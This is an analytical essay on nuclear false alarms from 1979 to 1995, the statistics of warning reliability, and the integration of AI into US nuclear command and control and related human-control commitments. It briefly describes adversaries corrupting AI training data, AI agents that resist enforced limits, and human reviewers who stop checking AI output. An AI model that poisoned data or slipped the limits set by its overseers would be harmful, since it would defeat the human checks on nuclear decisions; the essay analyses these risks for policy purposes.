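On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD had been testing its computers with a simulated attack, and the simulation had reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure. His investigators still could not reproduce it after four months.

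The exercise's designers had made the data look like an attack. In an explanation to President Carter, attached to Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the data was false. But officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles from Nebraska, also received some data directly from the sensors. Within about a minute, people at all three places had noticed contradictions. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have tracked them had picked up nothing.

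According to Brown, a threat assessment conference rejected the warning in under six minutes. A short Air Force history, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes. Either delay would have used up much of the time before a missile from a nearby submarine landed. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

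The alarm may have come closer to reaching Carter than Brown's memo suggests. In a memoir that the Archive quotes, Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned in a phone call in the middle of the night that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. In a second call, he heard that the number was 2,200. A minute before he meant to ring the president, he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Gates was repeating Brzezinski's story many years later, and three calls are hard to fit into six minutes.

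Brzezinski may have confused two alarms. A month earlier, at four in the morning on 3 October, his military assistant, William Odom, had taken a call about a single missile off the coast of Oregon. The radar had in fact detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

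NORAD had earlier asked for money for a separate computer for testing, but had not received it. After the November alarm it built a test centre outside the mountain for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring overall because the system had corrected its errors before they could "cascade in a dangerous way", but he was much less comfortable seven months later.

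### The failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty chip worth 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The rest of the sequence, which Defense Secretary Brown described to Carter in *False Missile Alert* (1980), made little sense. After six minutes, SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen, which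 received its data by another route, showed nothing unusual.

Hart and Goldwater report that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts had different numbers. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which the senators describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference also triggered other procedures. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

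Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. New software meant to catch them failed, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. GAO was probably wrong to count this alarm as a threat assessment conference, because Brown's memo says it got only as far as a missile display conference and the Senate list of threat assessment conferences leaves it out. Brown told Carter that the June alarms had weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

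The investigators disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had "in no way" been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and SAC's precautions were easy to reverse. GAO thought the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 it told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were considering whether anyone would have launched a missile. Lesser moves could also have been dangerous, because Soviet officers might have noticed American bombers preparing to take off and begun their own preparations. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, a defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

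NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a screen that showed its staff what it was sending to the other posts, which they previously had no way of knowing. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), also records a new rule that SAC would normally wait for NORAD's confidence assessment or for data straight from the sensors before alerting its crews. These were sensible repairs to the known faults, but others remained, and in 1985 GAO found that NORAD's system was still reporting false events.

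### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker near Moscow where Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was monitoring data from early-warning satellites. A panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. It then reported more launches, five in most accounts, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

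PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* calls this the "autumn equinox incident". The usual explanation is that the sun, the clouds and a satellite happened to line up so that reflected sunlight looked like a rocket's flame. The satellite system was new, and its designers had apparently not allowed for this alignment.

An American intercontinental missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had only a few minutes to make his report. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so a handful made no sense to him. Neither radar nor telescopes confirmed the launches. He wasn't sure, but he telephoned his commanders and told them the alarm was false.

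Pavel Podvig, a senior researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, disagrees with the common belief that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He told Korducki that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information." Petrov was several levels below the leadership, and the alert had gone up the chain automatically. Officers at higher command posts would have made their own checks. If they had also believed the alert, Soviet leaders would first have issued the preliminary command that Perimeter also used, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage in contradicting a computer system that the Soviet military was very proud of.

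Podvig is probably right about the procedure. But the Soviet military also wanted to be able to fire on warning, as General Korobushin said, and frightened leaders might not have kept to the slower plan. Confirmation from Petrov would at least have given them one less reason to doubt the warning.

His reasoning was good but would not work in every case. An officer who dismisses any warning of an attack that looks too small will miss a real attack that begins with a few missiles. The lack of radar confirmation was also weak evidence at first, since missiles just leaving American silos would still have been below the Soviet radars' horizon.

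### The Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). This time the equipment had correctly detected a real rocket, and the problem was to decide what it was for.

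Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, but the one that caused the 1995 alarm was much bigger. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) describes it as roughly the size of a Trident II, an American submarine missile. Russian planners worried about an attack that began with a single missile, which would explode at high altitude and blind their radars to the missiles that followed. Petrov's argument that an attack with only a handful of missiles made no sense would therefore have done little to reassure them.

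The Norwegian scientists had asked their foreign ministry to notify neighbouring countries on 21 December, giving a launch window of 15 January to 10 February. The Oslo Nuclear Project, which used Norwegian archives, confirms that Norway told the Russian authorities. According to the museum, a bureaucratic error kept the notice from reaching Russian officials. Russian press accounts suggest that it arrived but nobody passed it on to the military. In either case, the radar crews did not know about it.

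Russian officers worked out within minutes that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia. Satellites watching the American missile fields would also have shown that no large attack was under way. The officers had little time, because a missile launched from a submarine off Norway could have reached Moscow in much less than half an hour.

Accounts differ on how far the alarm travelled. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects accounts from both countries. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", arguing that President Boris Yeltsin had opened his nuclear briefcase and could have ordered a launch. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin while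 the rocket was in flight, and finds it plausible that officials staged the scene for him a day later. He rates the danger at three out of ten.

Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and a Russian newspaper suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. Podvig relies partly on conversations with unnamed insiders, but his version fits early Russian reports that radar officers quickly recognised the rocket as harmless. R. James Woolsey, who had stepped down as head of the CIA shortly before the launch, later described the Russian reaction as "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness" and not a full alert.

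### How often a warning is real

A single warning can be weak evidence of an attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. The American system raised false alarms far more often than that in 1979 and 1980.

Over 100 million days, one would expect 100 attacks and about 1,000 false alarms. The sensor would detect 99.9 of the attacks, so only about 100 of the 1,100 warnings, or 9%, would be real. An officer who knew only that the alarm had sounded should think it was probably false, even though the sensor gives a false alarm less than once in a lifetime.

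This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. If *b* is the base rate (the daily chance of an attack), *d* the share of attacks that the sensor detects and *f* the daily chance of a false alarm, the probability that a warning is real is approximately *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + *f*). Better detection hardly changes this probability, which would still be 9% with a perfect detector and 8% with one that missed a tenth of attacks. Reducing false alarms matters far more. If there were a tenth as many, half of the warnings would be real.

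The base rate matters just as much, but nobody knows it because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. If the chance of an attack rose to one in 1,000 per day during a severe crisis, the same alarm from the same sensor would be 99% likely to be real. Two officers could therefore trust the equipment equally and still disagree about whether their country was under attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relations with Moscow were fairly calm in November 1979, which made people sceptical of the warning from the start. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American alarms, argues that the outcomes could have been worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

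A crisis can also make false alarms more common, because both sides move forces and hold exercises. An officer who accounts for the higher risk of attack but forgets the higher rate of false alarms will be too ready to believe a warning.

### What a second sensor adds

Now suppose there is a second sensor that works differently but is just as good, and the alarm sounds only if both report an attack on the same day. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one day in ten billion. But suppose also that a shared fault, such as bad data in a computer that handles both signals, triggers both sensors on one day in a million.

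| Illustrative system, over 100 million days | Real warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99.9 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 99.8 | 0.01 | 99.99% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault | 99.8 | 100 | 50% |

Requiring a second sensor to confirm a warning turns it from probably false to almost certainly real, and causes almost no missed attacks. But the shared fault removes most of this benefit, even though it is ten times rarer than each sensor's own false alarms. A third sensor does not help if the same fault can affect it. For 99% of warnings from both sensors to be real, engineers would have to limit the shared fault to about one day in 100 million, or once in 270,000 years.

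Hart and Goldwater called the use of both satellites and radars a fundamental feature of the American warning system's design. In 1979 and 1980, however, the errors arose in computers that handled data after it left the sensors. These errors could have affected every command post if NORAD's display had been the only one, but the other posts were protected by a separate line from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine missiles. Data from the remaining radars went only to NORAD, so SAC could not check a false count of intercontinental missiles against every sensor that should have detected them.

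The order in which the sensors report is also evidence. In June 1978, a computer error at a radar that detects missiles late in their flight led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, wrote that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because that radar is one of the last in the warning sequence.

AI software that merged all the data into one assessment could use this kind of evidence faster than a person. It would also create a new shared path for errors, unless officers could still see the separate signals. It might have done badly in November 1979, because engineers would have to train it mainly on simulated attacks, and the data that appeared at NORAD was a simulated attack. Unless the software also compared the display with the raw sensor data, it could easily have rated the exercise as a near-perfect match for a real attack.

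### The limits of testing

The failure rates in these examples are extremely hard to demonstrate. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of trials, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need a run of successes so long that a system with failure rate *p* would achieve it only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *n* of about 3 divided by *p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

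Engineers need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that a false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000. If each trial is a day of normal operation, that takes about 820 years. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 474,000 trials, and strictly speaking, engineers have to start again after a significant change to the software. Demonstrating a shared-fault rate of one in 100 million days would take more than 800,000 years.

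A computer can simulate thousands of days in an afternoon, but the rule holds only if the trials are representative of what the system will face in use. A simulation of the Soviet satellites that left out sunlight reflecting off clouds could have run for a million days without producing Petrov's alarm, and the extra trials would only have made the engineers more confident.

In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to life-critical software. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that the usual statistical methods require impossible amounts of testing. Airliner designers, for example, commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this by testing one computer would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler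 and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the rate at which engineers have been finding and fixing faults, and concluded that these could not solve the problem.

Engineers could build an ultra-reliable system by having several less reliable programs, each written by a different team, vote on the result, but only if the programs fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 trials, three independent programs will fail together only once in a billion, and engineers could test each one separately with about 3,000 trials. Butler and Finelli thought nobody could establish that independence. A companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argues that experiments cannot confirm it at such low failure rates and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. Measuring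 how often programs fail together is as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. The same objection applies to Lowther and McGiffin's plan to have several algorithms agree before an automatic launch.

Parnas had argued that designers of a missile shield could not know what an enemy would do. Butler and Finelli's argument applies even when engineers know the conditions perfectly, because testing would still require too many trials.

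Later work suggests that software reliability can be measured to some extent. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that engineers can justify only relatively modest claims about it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written for a British defence laboratory, shows that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

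About 300 representative trials without an error are enough to show that a program's error rate is below 1%. That could be good enough for a tool that helps an officer sort signals while other people check its output. But a system that launches missiles by itself needs a failure rate so low that no feasible test could establish it.

### Whether people do better

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that nobody has tested people to this standard either. Four alarms without a disaster prove very little. Even if officers and leaders had a 53% chance of mishandling each alarm, they would get through four in a row about one time in 20. The same calculation for all 147 American conferences about possible threats lowers this upper limit from 53% to about 2%, but very few of those conferences came near a decision to launch.

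The sample is also biased, because a false alarm that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to record it. Smaller mistakes can go unrecorded too. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its own equipment, though its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. Less is known about false alarms on the Soviet side.

People also made many mistakes in the cases that came to light. NORAD tested software on the live warning system. SAC sent crews to their aircraft twice in four days because of the same false signal. Somebody in Oslo or Moscow lost track of a notice that would have explained the Norwegian rocket. Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers of 1980 but noted "an air of confusion" after the controllers had recognised the data as false, and wondered whether the same people could have coped with a real attack that began with a burst of bad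 data.

Still, people caught some of these errors by using general knowledge. The officers of 1980 knew without a rule that 220 missiles could not land unnoticed, and Petrov used his knowledge of American strategy, which the satellite software did not take into account. People also make different mistakes from one another at least some of the time, whereas every copy of a program makes the same mistake. But officers' errors are only partly independent, because they share training, checklists and often screens.

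AI could help most as another independent check. In the example with a shared fault, half of the 200 double warnings are real. Suppose an AI program examines each one, recognises 90% of the false warnings and wrongly doubts 1% of the real ones. It would pass 99 real warnings and 10 false ones, so a warning that passed would be 91% likely to be real. But if the program relied on the same corrupted data and recognised only 10% of the false warnings, it would pass 99 real ones and 90 false ones. The probability would then rise only from 50% to 52%, and an officer who took the program's agreement as confirmation would be worse off than one without the program.

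Not all of these faults required AI to catch. In 1980 an ordinary program could have compared the number of missiles in NORAD's messages with the number that the sensors had detected, and NORAD installed a similar check afterwards. The Soviet satellite alarm is a better case for AI, since software that learns from past data might recognise reflected sunlight, though only after someone had recorded examples of it. In 1995 a program could have matched the rocket to Norway's launch notice within seconds, if someone had entered the notice.

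Such a check is also easier to justify if it can only flag a warning as possibly false and never order a launch. If it wrongly flags a warning of a real attack, officers can still look at the sensors and overrule it, though this uses up some of the few minutes the president has to decide.

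## AI in US nuclear warning and decision support, and the promise of human control

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) wants AI to speed up the work that leads to a nuclear decision, and it promises that people will keep control of the decision. Officials rarely name the programs involved, which makes it hard to tell how far the plans have progressed. The promise is clearest about the launch order, which hardly anyone in Washington proposes to automate, and much vaguer about the warning assessments and strike options a president would see.

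### From warning data to strike plans

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, gave NC3 five functions: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting nuclear plans to events, connecting the president with his advisers, transmitting his orders, and managing the forces. Hays sees a possible use for AI in all five.

Most of the known projects concern warning. Besides the Northrop Grumman software that sorts missile tracks, Hays mentions Missile Defense Agency experiments with algorithms that pick out missiles in cluttered surroundings. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi adds that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings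 of earlier ones, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Looking for odd readings would have helped in June 1980 only if the software had also monitored the computers between the sensors and the screens, where the faulty chip was.

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions progress in using AI to protect NC3 networks against hackers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing programs that would defend military networks without waiting for a person. Hays suggests AI could also reroute messages around jamming or damage faster than people can.

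The proposals for planning are more ambitious and less advanced. Hays wants tools that model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an enemy's reactions and identify options that planners have overlooked. After a first strike, software could estimate which American forces and communication links had survived.

| Task | Project or proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting large data streams | STRATCOM's general use of AI | In use, according to its commander in March 2026 |
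| Protecting NC3 networks from hackers | AI cybersecurity tools | Under way, according to Scharre and Depp |
| Sorting missile tracks | Northrop Grumman software for the Space Force | In development in 2024 |
| Combining sensor and intelligence data | Defense Innovation Unit | Planned |
| Picking out missiles from clutter | Missile Defense Agency algorithms | Experiments |
| Defending networks without human help | DARPA | Research |
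| Rerouting messages, modelling escalation, assessing damage | Hays | Suggested |
| Forecasting how China would respond to a strike | Peters | Suggested |

The military is also building AI into conventional systems that could later serve nuclear forces. One large programme aims to connect sensors, weapons and headquarters across all the services. Hays considers its tools for detecting threats and sharing data directly relevant to NC3. The Air Force's contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, had no formal role in nuclear operations when he wrote.

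Public statements about how much of this is already happening are hard to reconcile. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's project to analyse drone video and other imagery with AI. In January 2026 Hays wrote that the United States had made no explicit decision to use AI at the critical decision points in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Two months later the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) described AI as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", in a statement quoted in a July speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. By September the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a campaigning group, was warning that the integration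 was under way (*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*).

All four could be right, because AI could be integral to STRATCOM's daily work of analysing intelligence, writing plans and maintaining networks without affecting the confidence grade that officers give a warning. Scharre and Depp thought in June that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But planning and intelligence analysis also inform nuclear decisions, so AI can still influence those decisions even if nuclear AI is a low priority.

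### The case for AI advice

STRATCOM argues for AI on the grounds of speed and volume. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In October 2024, in remarks that Kimball quotes, he said that AI gives "decision advantage" and could help the military use conventional and nuclear forces together more effectively.

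Hays supports AI for some of the same jobs but puts resilience ahead of speed. He would rather have a system that gets gradually worse when parts of it fail than one that is very fast until it collapses. He sorts possible uses by risk. Monitoring equipment, scheduling repairs and playing the enemy in training exercises are low-risk. Sorting information for a command centre, helping to choose targets and rerouting messages are medium-risk. Rerouting is risky because software that looks for the quickest working path could leave a key official off the call and so shift authority without anyone deciding to.

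His high-risk group includes automatic launch, warning assessments from opaque models that leave people less time, and crisis advice that people under pressure treat as authoritative. But crisis advice is also among the uses he recommends, so the same program can be a good idea or a very dangerous one, depending on how its users behave when they have only a few minutes to decide.

Peters, whose article first appeared in *RealClear Defense*, has slower decisions in mind. In a war with China, American planners would want to know how far they could go before China used a nuclear weapon. He imagines a model that draws on profiles of Chinese leaders, China's aims, the forces on each side and how much each side has at stake. For a conventional attack on a naval base on Hainan island, its output might be:

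- a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan
- a 20% chance of no response
- a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam
- a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii

Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. If the president had already ordered a nuclear strike in reply to a Chinese one, they could also use the model to look for the option most likely to end the war.

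Peters's planners might have hours or days to rerun the model with different assumptions and argue about the results, which an officer judging a warning cannot do. The model's percentages also look far more exact than anyone could justify. Even if there were comparable crises to learn from, it would take about 400 of them to show that a risk the model estimated at 2% was really 4%.

A model like this might be more useful for identifying which assumptions matter. China bases nuclear-missile submarines on Hainan. Suppose the combined chance of a nuclear response rose from 12% to 40% when planners assumed that Chinese leaders would see the attack as an attempt to destroy those submarines. The planners should not believe the 40%, but they would know to ask the intelligence agencies, before anyone bombed the base, how Chinese leaders would interpret the attack.

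Peters argues that if models can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* similarly proposes judging AI advice against the alternative rather than against perfection. This standard is fair, because officers and presidents also misjudge their enemies, but it is hard to apply, because nobody has a score for human or AI forecasts of nuclear war. Both could be scored on smaller events, such as China's reactions to naval patrols or new sanctions, though a good score would be only weak evidence of reliability in a decision to use nuclear weapons.

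The evaluation also has to compare an officer with the software to an officer without it. A program that is more accurate than the officer can still make the two perform worse together than they could, if he stops noticing mistakes he would once have caught.

### False confidence from linked systems

Shanahan agrees that AI could make a crisis safer in some ways, such as by improving early warning, and he sees little risk in using it behind the scenes on weapon safety and security. But he worries that a small error could grow as one program's output becomes another's input, leaving leaders confident in a picture based on very little evidence. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a huge number of non-nuclear sensors and networks feed into nuclear systems or could.

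An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose analysts think there is a 1% chance that Russia is preparing to attack. An image-recognition program then reports that Russian mobile missiles are leaving their bases, and such a report is ten times as likely before an attack as at other times. The report should raise the estimated chance to about 9%. It then goes to a language model that writes an intelligence summary and to a program that rates threats, and both warn of an attack. An officer who treats the three outputs as independent evidence will multiply the odds by ten three times and arrive at 91%, even though all three depend on one program's reading of the same images.

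Linked AI programs could also hide which sensor produced which data. Knowing this helped officers reject the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. Shanahan is especially concerned about AI systems outside NC3, because the people making nuclear decisions may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading.

An enemy could also introduce the error deliberately. Hays's scenario for a war with Russia opens with months of cyber attacks, including attempts to corrupt the data used to train American AI. Shanahan expects adversaries to try faking recordings of leaders and using language models to write disinformation that distorts the signs analysts watch for. If several programs learn from the same public sources, one successful forgery could reach all of them.

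In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that language models were still too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then. His argument about linked systems holds up better. A more accurate model passes on fewer mistakes, but its users have less reason to check it, and the remaining mistakes may be the ones that look most plausible. He is also wary of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision, because enforcing limits on what an agent does is much harder than giving it a job.

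AI can add to the pressure on a president without being part of NC3. Shanahan points out that if a rival's AI could reliably track mobile missiles and the submarines that now allow a president to wait, a country might doubt that its forces would survive a first strike and be more tempted to fire early. A mistaken belief that the rival could do this might have the same effect.

Sources disagree about whether AI would relieve or worsen information overload. Agahi expects it to help analysts who cannot keep up with the data during a crisis. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information, amplify their blind spots and speed up escalation. The effect probably depends on the task. Programs that generate forecasts and options add to the information people must review, while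 filtering data reduces it but could remove something important.

The American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning from conventional war about relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. A nuclear warning would also involve hurried checking, and the strike is better evidence about that than about any particular software, because armies bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI.

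### What governments have promised

In its 2022 posture review, the United States made its broadest promise, to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Cotton repeated the promise to the Senate in 2025. The word "informing" appears to extend it to warning and advice as well as the launch.

Britain, France and the United States used very similar wording in a 2022 UN working paper, though Shanahan notes that the paper never mentions AI. The State Department included a similar sentence in its first draft of an international declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

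In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for a step like this earlier that year, now call it valuable but think much work remains. The agreement is not binding, and unlike the working paper, it covers only the decision to launch, not "informing" that decision. Together the two texts cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Britain, France and China. Russia, which still runs Perimeter, joined neither.

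Congress also included a statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists include checks on whether a launch order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to carry it out.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier would prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee's bill does not.

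The House committee's version is less strict and leaves more to the Pentagon, but one part of it goes further in covering AI that gives advice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require guidelines for AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate committee's rules would get through Congress.

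| Commitment | Force | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Policy | Yes, where they are "critical to informing" a decision |
| British, French and US working paper, 2022 | Political statement | Yes, in similar words, without mentioning AI |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Non-binding agreement | No |
| Defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Policy statement in law | Partly, through its general reference to safeguards |
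| Pentagon statement, February 2026 | Description of current plans | No |
| Senate committee bill, June 2026 | Binding if passed | Its nuclear ban covers only the launch decision |
| House committee bill, June 2026 | Guidelines required if passed | Yes, for the use of force in general |

In February 2026 the Pentagon said that no policy under consideration would let AI decide to use nuclear weapons. That statement covers only its current plans, which can change as easily as the policies behind OpenAI's contract. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its main directive on autonomous weapons, which was only three years old.

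The broadest wording is therefore in documents that a president can replace, while the toughest proposal in Congress covers the decision to launch, which presidents least want to give up. A leader would lose power by letting a machine launch missiles, so he gives up little by promising not to. Faster warnings and better plans could bring a military advantage, and governments have not ruled out using AI for them.

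### A free decision on prepared material

In a hypothetical crisis, satellites detect what may be 30 launches from Russia. Software discards eight of the signals as glare and recommends grading the rest as high confidence. An officer approves the grade by the fourth minute. At the tenth minute, the radars detect nothing. The software was trained on simulated attacks in which Russia jams the radars first, so it treats the lack of a signal as jamming and leaves the grade unchanged.

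Meanwhile, a planning program has compared the prepared strike options with the assessment and ranked them by how many American missiles would escape destruction, which puts waiting last. The screen has room for only three options, so waiting is not shown. A forecasting model estimates a 70% chance that Russia will stop fighting after a limited American strike. The president listens to the briefing, rejects the top option as too violent and chooses the second.

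All 30 signals were glare.

The president decided freely and even overruled the software, so the decision complied with the Biden–Xi agreement and would also comply with the Senate's ban. The posture review is harder to apply, because a person was in the loop for the confidence grade only if approving a recommendation is enough. The promise of human control doesn't define how much the officer has to know or do. An officer who had seen the satellite and radar data separately might have asked why the radars had detected nothing, the question that ended the alarm of November 1979.

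AI that helps to prepare nuclear options in peacetime is much easier to justify than AI that chooses among them during an alarm. Presidents have always chosen from options that other people prepared. The book in the "football" is a menu, and the officers who wrote it also decided what to leave out, so a menu isn't sinister just because a program helped to write it. But officers can review the book for months, and a president who takes the trouble can ask them to defend it. A menu that software assembles between the fourth and tenth minutes of an alarm has had no such review.

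### Making human control testable

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. These safeguards work only if a government can carry them out and someone can verify that it has. Proposals from soldiers, researchers and Congress are fairly practical to carry out, but most are hard to verify when a foreign government has to do the checking.

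The value of having a human in the loop depends on how many of the software's errors that person catches, which is harder to establish than whether a person is present. Suppose officers review the assessments of a program that gets 2% of them wrong. If they catch 90% of the errors, 0.2% of all assessments reach the next stage with a mistake. If they catch 10%, 1.8% do, nine times as many.

The speed at which operators approve a program's recommendations does not reveal whether they are checking them, because an operator checking an excellent program would look much the same as one who has stopped checking. New Paradigms Forum repeats a press account of Project Maven operators agreeing with the software in quick succession ("Accept. Accept. Accept."). It adds that, for all an outsider can tell, the system works extremely well.

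Trainers could tell them apart by planting errors in the software's output and counting how many the officers found under realistic time limits. By the rule of three, if officers caught 30 planted errors out of 30, the trainers could be 95% confident that officers would miss fewer than 10% of errors of that kind. This is a modest result, but a military could get it in a few days. The planted errors would have to be varied and plausible, and officers who knew a test was coming would be unusually alert. Trainers would also need a network completely separate from the live one, to avoid a repeat of NORAD's 1979 alarm.

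Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Labeling each document would take little effort and would let a general ask whether three reports share a source. However, the label may be lost when an analyst pastes a paragraph from a model into a report and a colleague quotes the report in a briefing. Software could automatically attach a record of origin to each piece of data, but only on systems built to keep that record, and much of NC3 is old.

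The Senate committee's bill would require military AI systems to keep records of how they select targets and to let operators intervene. It would also set up a central record of failures and near misses, which could prevent gaps like the one in NORAD's records before June 1980. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to make sure the systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

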